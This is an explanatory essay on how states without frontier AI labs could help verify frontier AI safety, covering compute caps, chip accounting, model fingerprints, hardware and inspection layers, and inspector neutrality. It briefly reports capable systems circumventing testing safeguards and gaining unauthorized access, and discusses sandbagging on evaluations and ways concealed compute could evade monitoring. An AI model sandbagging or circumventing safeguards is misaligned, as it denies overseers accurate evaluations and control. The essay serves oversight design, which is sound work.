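# What States Without Frontier AI Labs Can Contribute to Verifying Frontier AI Safety

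## Frontier AI, the states that lack it, and their demand for outside checks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a model that qualified in 2024 would not qualify now. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions, translate and plan. A handful of companies build frontier models. Most of these companies are American, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Roughly 190 other states use these models or are affected by how others use them. They want to know whether the models are safe and whether the companies and governments in charge of them keep their promises, and they have to find out from the outside.

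Few companies build frontier models, mainly because compute is expensive. Compute means the computing work that goes into a model, or the chips that do it. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its developer shows otherwise. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10¹⁰ seconds to do that much work, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need just under twelve days. The largest training runs go well past the EU's threshold, so a newcomer needs a very large building full of chips, the electricity to run them,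 and people who can keep them working for months.

Most of that hardware is in the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

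Countries without frontier AI labs are still exposed to the risks. A company in California can sell access to a new model in Nairobi and Oslo on the day of release. Some developers publish their models' weights, after which anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall it. An attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's network can be in a different country from both the hospital and the company that made the model. In September 2026 a group of national leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. The exposure may be worse in some places than in the countries where the labs are. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa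 and the Caribbean, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. A tester in San Francisco is unlikely to notice problems in those languages.

Governments have begun to set up their own bodies to evaluate advanced AI models. These are generally called safety institutes, though their names vary. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), governments commended such bodies for research, testing and guidance. That list does not include licensing or policing.

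Pre-deployment testing is the most relevant part of their work here. Before releasing a model, a company gives the evaluators access to it. They test it on dangerous tasks, such as planning a cyberattack or helping with work on a pathogen, and try to use prompts to get past its safeguards. They then report what they found, and the company fixes the problem, delays the release, or goes ahead anyway. Tanner and colleagues note that CAISI has agreements to do this testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A state without a lab has as much interest in the results as a state with one, but a much weaker claim to access.

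### Which states count as non-frontier

A frontier state, as the term is used here, is one whose companies build frontier models and which can regulate them directly. Today these are mainly the United States and China. All other states are non-frontier states, even if they have smaller AI companies, data centres or a chip industry. This division is crude, since it groups together countries as different as Germany and Tuvalu.

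The definition is more useful if it separates four things that a state may have or lack: a frontier lab, legal power over a frontier lab, compute on its own soil, and skill at evaluating models. The United States has all four, while many states have none. States that have only some of them are more common than one might expect, and they are the hard cases for the definition.

The United Kingdom is the hardest of these states to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work there, so geographically Britain has a frontier lab. But the lab's American parent company, Alphabet, controls the weights and the money, and can overrule the London office on when a model is released. Parliament could still pass a law about what Google DeepMind's staff may do in Britain, a power the French and Japanese parliaments lack. Google could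 respond by moving the work, although that would be slow and costly if the researchers did not want to move with it. Britain probably belongs with the non-frontier states, because it could not stop a Gemini release on its own, but this classification is a judgement, and a determined British government could make it harder to defend. Britain's safety institute is among the most experienced in the world at evaluating models, and would remain so if Google DeepMind left.

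France has the reverse problem. Mistral AI is a French company under French law, and its executives met with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. But its models trail those of the leading American labs. The French government therefore has full legal power over a lab that isn't at the frontier. Canada is in much the same position with Cohere, which builds language models mainly for businesses.

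Either country's position could change. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI, on the same day as its appeal on competitiveness, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026). Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026), published the next day, described the companies in its headline as setting out to "win the AI race". So far these are only announcements, a few days old. If a similar effort produced a frontier model, France would become a frontier state and would have to think about being checked as well as checking others.

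South Korea also has companies that train their own large models, and those models are not at the frontier either. Its influence comes instead from Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips require. The country also has a safety institute and co-hosted the 2024 summit that produced the Seoul statement. It therefore has some evaluation skill and an industrial position that is not in the list of four.

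The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state with compute but no frontier lab. Its research institutes have published their own models, none of them at the frontier, and American companies are partners in very large data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government has authority over the buildings, the power supply and the people who enter, but not over the decisions of an American lab that rents the machines. How useful control of the buildings is for verification depends on what an observer can learn from them, which is a fairly difficult technical question.

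States' legal power also varies. Any state can set conditions for what companies sell on its territory. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Regulators have real leverage over foreign companies when their market is large, and very little when it is small. Even a large market doesn't give them the power to enter a data centre in Texas.

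### What these states asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It contains three demands, each addressed to a different party.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
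- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

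The leaders want testing to be mandatory, but they address this first demand to companies, which cannot make it mandatory for their competitors. Only the US and Chinese governments could do that for most frontier labs, and the Call does not name them. The signatories ask for something for themselves only in the second demand. The wording of the third, "explore creating", is cautious.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at launch, according to the Finnish president's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. Britain, France and South Korea had not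 joined. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The count had reached 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Its headline also said that the United States and China had stayed out.

Seven weeks after the launch, at a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded some of the companies themselves to sign a document. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made three commitments.

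The first is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. They also gave the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national safety institutes, a role in making results comparable and accessible across regions.

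The second concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, and to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

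The third is to share information about serious incidents and to set up early warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states and ten companies, with a note that updates would follow. The Dutch list of 10 November, the latest official one with names, has nine of each. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, without naming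 them.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Two of the three leading American developers therefore made promises to foreign heads of government without their own government joining, and the third made none.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. The wording largely supports these criticisms. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by carrying on as before. They also promise to comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but for an American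 lab the most obvious such authority is the US government, which has not made testing compulsory. No one is responsible for deciding whether a signatory has broken its word. None of the three commitments includes the word "verification". The French and Dutch versions list it in the preamble among the matters that need "tangible and immediate results", and the Dutch text uses it nowhere else. The Canadian version omits it from that sentence, perhaps because of a late edit.

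Still, the declaration includes specific promises by named companies, such as disclosing known risks or having a working shutdown mechanism, and outsiders can ask for evidence that these promises are being kept. Before November, outsiders mostly had to rely on each company's own policies.

The last big meeting of the year was a special summit on AI safety, held by Barbados and the United Nations in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is a short deadline for the UN, and Guterres leaves office at the end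 of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to it.

An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, whether a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both and argued that the power to end the service should be a condition of the sale. Macron, speaking by video, made a related proposal that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. allAfrica reported both leaders' remarks. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a lab would lose almost no revenue by refusing a condition that Barbados set alone. It would lose much more by refusing the same condition from the whole EU, and Macron's proposal depends on that difference.

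These states want help building their own AI capacity as well as checks on frontier AI, and they are not united in demanding inspections of American and Chinese labs. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants at the Bridgetown summit asked for both. They urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and they proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, so that every country would have a basic level of compute. The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is largely an appeal for investment in the Global South. The two goals overlap only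 when a country learns to test models in its own languages, which gives it both capacity and some safety. Otherwise they compete for the same money and diplomats.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

On paper, American policy is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, and officials decide in a classified process which models it covers. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that nobody yet knows whether the early access will feed CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The leaders who demanded mandatory testing with independent evaluators in September are therefore asking for more than the American government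 has claimed for itself.

The United States has had other diplomatic priorities. At the Geneva dialogue in July, the American delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth. In June, the State Department gathered partners for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined then and signed the Call in September, so signing evidently did not mean siding against the United States. Some signatories also have supply relationships with American industry that they would be reluctant to risk.

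The Chinese government talks much more warmly about international cooperation and wants to organise it. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. In July, a Chinese state research academy also launched an initiative that invites organisations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. This comes closer to outside checks, but pooling test methods doesn't give foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models, and Tanner and colleagues describe no offer of such access.

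Neither government has promised access, so non-frontier states have to start from what they already hold. They could try to fill four roles. An evaluator tests models through its own safety institute or together with others. A monitor or inspector measures activity from a distance or sends people with an agreed right to enter a site. A supplier with leverage attaches conditions to the chips, machines or materials that frontier labs need. A host provides territory for monitoring equipment, data centres or an international body. None of these roles requires having a frontier lab, but they need very different resources. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could attempt all four. Barbados might host an institution and could test how models behave in its creole.

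## What verification means and which claims can be checked

Verification gives one party evidence that another party's specific claim is true or that its specific promise is being kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), calls the party making the claim the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier, terms it borrows from computer security. The Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party.

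Some definitions are narrower. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Under that definition, a check by Norway on whether OpenAI had kept its Paris promises would not count as verification, because OpenAI is not a state. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also covers claims by AI developers. The broader definition suits non-frontier states better, because many of the promises they can cite come from companies.

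No verification method gives certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of the available methods, refers only to "greater confidence" that the other side is following the rules. How much confidence is enough is a political decision. A government might accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a late safety report but want a much lower chance of missing a secret military model.

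Verification is easy to confuse with evaluation and transparency. Suppose a lab promises not to release a model until outside testers have checked whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Their testing is evaluation, and they learn something about the model from it whether or not the lab made a promise. Publishing the scores is transparency. It gives others a definite claim to check, but readers still can't tell whether the scores are right. Verifying the lab's promise means establishing that the tests took place before release and on the same model that was released, which even an excellent evaluation by a safety institute may not establish.

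Monitoring and inspection both collect evidence. Monitoring is continuous or repeated measurement, often from a distance, and inspection is a visit by people with an agreed right to enter a site. A satellite picture of a huge new data centre verifies something only when someone compares it with the owner's list of declared sites. Harack and colleagues count monitoring and reporting as part of verification, but the permission required can be very different. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, need its consent, or depend on rules about the hardware. A small state can buy satellite pictures without asking anyone, but they don't show what the chips inside a data centre are computing. Harack and colleagues doubt that even spying would give a rival reliable, continuing access to those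 details.

Enforcement begins after someone detects a violation. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Verification and enforcement are harder to separate in two cases. First, engineers have proposed AI chips that would block prohibited work, so the same device would check compliance and enforce the rule. Whoever controlled such chips could switch off another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Second, a party may refuse to cooperate. Its refusal doesn't show that it cheated, but nuclear inspectors have learned to treat refusal as a warning, and an agreement can make refusal itself a breach.

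### From "this model is safe" to claims someone can check

Nobody can verify the statement "this model is safe" because it doesn't specify the danger, the users, or the acceptable level of risk. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a bank's network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models directly, and that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to an outsider.

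A verifier therefore needs narrower claims. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, treat the step from governance goals to "concrete, checkable claims" as a task in itself. Four claims cover much of what the non-frontier states asked for in 2026:

- No training run exceeded an agreed compute cap.
- A named test was run on this model and gave this result.
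- The model now in use is the one that the evaluators tested.
- An agreed safeguard is switched on.

The claim that nobody exceeded a cap on training compute is harder to check than it looks, because someone has to account for every large collection of chips. It is easier to check a developer's claim that one particular model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, because the developer can produce its records and a verifier can rerun parts of the work to see whether they match. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four parts. The verifier must establish that declared computing work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would choose the part where they were least likely to be caught, so excellent checks on three parts do little good if the fourth is weak.

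To verify a test result, the verifier needs to know that the right model was tested and that nobody altered the questions or the score. Even a verified result can mislead. A model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate, and Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems of evaluation. The test may also be a poor measure of the danger, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is at an early stage.

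Checking the third claim, that the model serving customers is the one that was tested, is more mechanical. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short string of characters that changes when the weights change. The testers record the string, and a later check compares it with the string from the machines that serve customers. It is difficult to be sure that the second string comes from the model that is answering. Companies also revise their models often, and each revision changes the string, so an agreement would have to specify how large a change requires a new test. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes a stricter claim among its examples, that the model running on particular machines, perhaps for a lab's internal research, is one that has passed specified evaluations.

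Safeguards are often filters that block certain requests or answers. Baker and colleagues point out that negotiators can often write rules about safeguards in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, which makes the rules testable. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article by Dong at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes records that would reveal any tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Such records could show that a filter was on at a given time, but not that it was a good filter or that it is still on. A claim that a filter is on means little for a model whose weights are public, since any user can remove the filter.

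The promises in the Paris Call can be sorted the same way. An observer could check a shutdown mechanism by watching a drill. To check that a company had disclosed its known risks, an outsider would have to find out what the company knew, probably from internal documents or employees.

### A compute cap in numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four would make training runs illegal above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Here we use the most permissive limit, 10²⁷. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit, and achieves 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

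- 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds of work.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 29 million chip-days.
- Spread over 90 days, it takes about 320,000 chips.

A run at the cap would occupy about 1.6% of the world's frontier AI chips for three months, based on the count of 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It would draw about 320 megawatts, at the paper's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which is as much as a mid-sized power station produces.

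Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most undisguised data centres with 10,000 or more H100s. A site with 10,000 would need almost eight years to reach the cap. Breaking it within a season would take a site about thirty times larger, or many smaller sites working together. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data. They also think a state trying to conceal its facilities could hide one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

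A model's dangerous properties are hard to detect physically. Its weights fit on portable storage devices, and a model that can plan a cyberattack uses no more electricity than one that can't. Testers can show that a dangerous ability exists by getting the model to demonstrate it. If they fail, the ability may be absent, or their prompts may have failed to bring it out. Chips are easier to verify because they are physical objects that can be counted, and a computation of 10²⁷ operations can't be done without enough of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that chips come from very few suppliers, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced ones.

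Finding the chips is not enough, because a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a model. One way to tell them apart is compute accounting, which tracks how the chips' time is used. A data centre with 400,000 of these chips has 36 million chip-days available over 90 days, and a training run at the cap needs 29 million. If the operator can prove that a little over 7 million chip-days went to other work, too few remain for a violation at that site.

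The same calculation leaves a much smaller margin for error when applied to the whole world. If all 20.2 million chips were equally fast, they would supply about 1.8 billion chip-days in the same period. To rule out a forbidden run by bookkeeping alone, verifiers would have to account for more than 98% of those chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, and that on the order of a million, about three times the number needed for the run, might remain unaccounted for after more work. There is no evidence that such a hidden cluster exists, but public information can't rule it out.

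Technical progress weakens the cap in two ways. First, better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed halves every year, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations will take 1.25 × 10²⁶ after three years, or about 40,000 chips running for 90 days. A developer could then build the dangerous model while obeying the cap. Second, newer chips perform the same number of operations with less equipment. If chips also became four times faster, 10,000 would be enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become unreliable at about that size.

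Governments could respond by lowering the cap. But at 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, a 90-day run takes only about 3,200 of the original chips. Far more organisations have that many, and a building that houses them is much harder to identify from above. Training is also no longer the only stage that matters, and Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may have to cover later refinement of a model and its everyday use. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit is likely to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most capable systems while defences against them are being developed, which is more modest than permanent prevention but probably more realistic.

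### Three approaches and six layers

Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. In oversight-based verification, people do the checking. For example, an auditor might read a lab's testing records and question its staff. The result depends on the auditor's access and honesty.

Proof-based verification relies on mathematics. A developer might prove, without handing over the model, that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 3% on an agreed test. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the right code and data were used.

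Infrastructure-based verification builds checks into the equipment. A device on a data centre's cables could record samples of the traffic between chips, and verifiers could compare the samples with the work the operator declared. The approaches can overlap, since a chip that signs a mathematical certificate of its own work is both infrastructure and a source of proof.

Baker and colleagues organise the field by where the evidence comes from. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own if fully developed:

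1. Security features built into AI chips could make them log their own work. This gives the clearest view of what a chip did, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its supply chain.
2. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips. Operators could add some versions to existing equipment, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
3. Analog sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use, and separate trusted computers could check whether the declared work accounts for them.
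4. Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward employees who report violations.
5. Interviews could reveal inconsistencies between what different employees say.
6. National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's consent, though outsiders would find their evidence hard to confirm.

The last three layers could start soonest. Whistleblowing and interviews have well-established precedents and need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined state. A whistleblower programme won't expose a violation if the few people who know about it are too loyal or too frightened to report it.

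The chip layer is already partly on the market, as features that protect customers' data. Britain's safety institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues do not expect the current features to withstand a capable attacker. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own security technologies and AMD's. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier chips.

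Estimates of how soon the taps and sensors could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and deploy some devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but they classify rules on computations in data centres as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, though one device for retrofitting to existing chips could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Those two years have now passed, and much of the 2026 literature still consists of designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording the traffic of a whole cluster, but someone still has to work out from the recordings whether the operator followed the rules.

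Proof-based methods are probably the furthest from routine use on frontier models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) proposes a design that collects evidence with network taps and examines it on computers cut off from outside networks. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, if they mature. Simpler cryptographic tools, such as model fingerprints, are usable now.

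Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for checks built into hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Part of that disagreement is about whom the checks must withstand. The Board considers the privacy features of the newest chips good enough for some checks already, but doubts that they are secure against everything a state could do. Canada might be able to use such a feature to check a promise that Cohere made willingly, even if the United States could not rely on it to check China. Non-frontier states that begin with cooperative companies can therefore use tools that the United States and China would reject for checking each other, and would learn where those tools fail.

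Some checks on chips could be in place sooner than more elaborate systems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines measures that the US government could introduce within about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and whether the use is allowed. Officials, exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry out the checks. The measures are designed for US export controls, but the paper suggests that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

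### Who holds the evidence, and what a third state adds

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons through their own national institutions, so two rivals don't necessarily need help from anyone else. For AI, whether they need help depends on the claim being checked. In the table, "third state" means any state other than the United States and China.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What a third state adds |
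|---|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the compute cap | Lists of chips and their locations; records of their work; independent measurements | Chip suppliers, data-centre operators and developers | A great deal, if it hosts large data centres or has key suppliers. Otherwise little beyond a second opinion. |
| A named test gave this result | The model's fingerprint, the test, and a record of the score that nobody could alter unnoticed | The developer has the model; the evaluator may keep the test secret | Tests that the rivals lack, especially in its own languages. The rivals could run their own tests without it. |
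| The model in use is the one tested | Matching fingerprints from the test and from the machines that serve users | The developer and the data-centre operator | Little, unless the model runs in a data centre on its territory. |
| An agreed safeguard is switched on | Settings, activity records and repeated trials of the service | Mainly the developer; users can observe part of it | Trials by local users and in local languages. It can't observe a lab's internal use. |

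Third states matter most for the compute cap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions, where checks based on the location of hardware may not reach them. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss a training run in Abu Dhabi. The United States and China could photograph the building, but they would need the Emirati government's cooperation to enter it. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every state that hosts AI computing on a large scale, which Washington and Beijing cannot make on other governments' behalf. South Korea's memory makers also have delivery records that would help verifiers estimate how many chips exist.

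The case is weaker for the other three claims, where the decisive evidence belongs to the developer. Kenya's testers could usefully check a model's safeguards in Swahili, but only on the public service. They could not establish from Nairobi which model a lab uses internally, and their neutrality would not give them access to the lab's records.

Besides helping the rivals, third states have their own reason to take part. If the American and Chinese governments checked each other and kept the findings secret, other countries would learn only that neither government had withdrawn. They would have no evidence about dangers that the two governments had agreed to tolerate. To reach their own conclusions, they would need both a right to see at least some of the findings and people who can interpret them.

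Those people can start work before any treaty exists. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), Siddiqui, who co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper, said rivals could work together on verification at relatively low risk. That is more plausible for research on the tools than for their use, since even the location of a data centre can be sensitive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has recommended that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. They might begin with model fingerprints and records of safeguards, which they could test with a willing company, without access to any rival's data centres.

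## Whether a state without frontier labs makes a more trusted checker

Non-frontier states already have one qualification for checking others, because they are not competing to build frontier AI. Diplomats tend to call this neutrality, but the word covers at least four things, and a state can have one without the others.

A checker has no stake in the result if it neither gains nor loses from what it finds. It is impartial if it applies the same rules to every party, regardless of its stake. It is politically neutral if it takes no side in the rivals' wider quarrel. Balance is a property of a team as a whole. Two partisans from opposite sides may together produce a fair report, which is why each party picks one arbitrator in many commercial arbitrations.

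A Norwegian inspector could be fair even though Norway belongs to NATO, and a neutral country's pension funds may own shares in the company being inspected. Other governments can check a state's alliances and investments before admitting its inspectors, but they can judge its conduct only after seeing it decide some cases. No state has yet done so under an international agreement on frontier AI.

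### The argument from having no labs

The clearest version of the argument is in the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026), which the Australian think tank published on 28 September, a week after the launch of the September 2026 Call. It urges the Australian government to fund research on AI verification, and the case for Australia comes down to four statements:

- A checker that has frontier labs may go easy on them.
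- It may also use inspections to learn how its rivals' labs work.
- A state without frontier labs has neither motive.
- Other states will therefore trust it more.

The fear of favouritism is well founded when a state checks its own labs. CAISI's tests of American models, however careful, are unlikely to reassure Beijing. But rivals can also check each other, and American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would, if anything, be too eager to find a violation. A false accusation can wreck an agreement, but the American government may still prefer inspectors with that bias because they are unlikely to miss much. The favouritism argument therefore counts heavily against self-inspection, but under mutual inspection it only supports having a third party to settle disputes between the two teams.

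The argument about spying is stronger. An inspector who sees the wrong screen could learn training methods that cost a lab a great deal to develop, and a rival lab could use them immediately. But a country without a frontier lab may also have a use for them. The Lowy Institute mentions efforts to develop Australian models and dismisses them as far behind the frontier, but a developer that is far behind may have the most to learn. A government can also pass the methods to an ally or trade them.

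A state without a frontier lab can still have other interests at stake. The Lowy Institute counts Australia's 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, as an advantage because researchers could test verification methods in them. But those data centres would also lose business if an agreement cut demand for computing. Other states might lean towards strictness, because a cap on frontier training gives everyone behind the frontier time to catch up. A Chinese or American lab could reasonably suspect an inspector's government of wanting that.

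The Lowy Institute concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States makes it unlikely to look neutral to Beijing, and claims only that Australia would be a credible contributor to a multilateral body. That claim is defensible, but it relies on the other members to offset Australia's loyalties, so it is mostly an argument for a body with balanced membership. The institute also cites a precedent from 1996, when one state was blocking the text of the nuclear test-ban treaty and Australia took the draft straight to the UN General Assembly. This showed diplomatic skill, and Australia's monitoring stations have since earned it technical standing, but neither required Beijing to accept an Australian's word about a Chinese site.

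### Five objections

The most obvious objection to trusting a state without frontier labs as a checker is that it may be allied with a state that has them. The usual reply is to pair inspectors from different camps. The other objections apply to some non-aligned countries too.

A state without frontier labs may be a less trusted checker if it depends on American technology. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, Anthropic gave European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, on 2 June 2026. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and it did not lift the order until 1 July. A government that had just lost its best tool for securing its hospitals might hesitate to sign a report against an American lab. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that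 reliance on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's political and strategic systems to decisions made elsewhere. The British think tank Chatham House describes a scenario in which some states commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access. The other superpower would then have little reason to trust inspectors from those states.

Nearly every country depends on foreign AI, though, so an agreement that excluded dependent states would have almost no states left to act as checkers. Inspectors can at least keep their evidence off foreign systems, but even that takes some effort. For example, *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) notes that users can reach Switzerland's public language model, Apertus, through Amazon's cloud service, among other providers.

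Inspectors from states without frontier labs could also leak what they see. Australia, Canada and Britain share intelligence closely with the United States through Five Eyes, so China would assume that whatever their inspectors saw would reach Washington. An international body could employ the inspectors itself and bind them to secrecy, but they might still be influenced by where they expect to work afterwards. It would be better to give inspectors less to leak, by using information barriers that reveal only the answer to an agreed question and not the data behind it.

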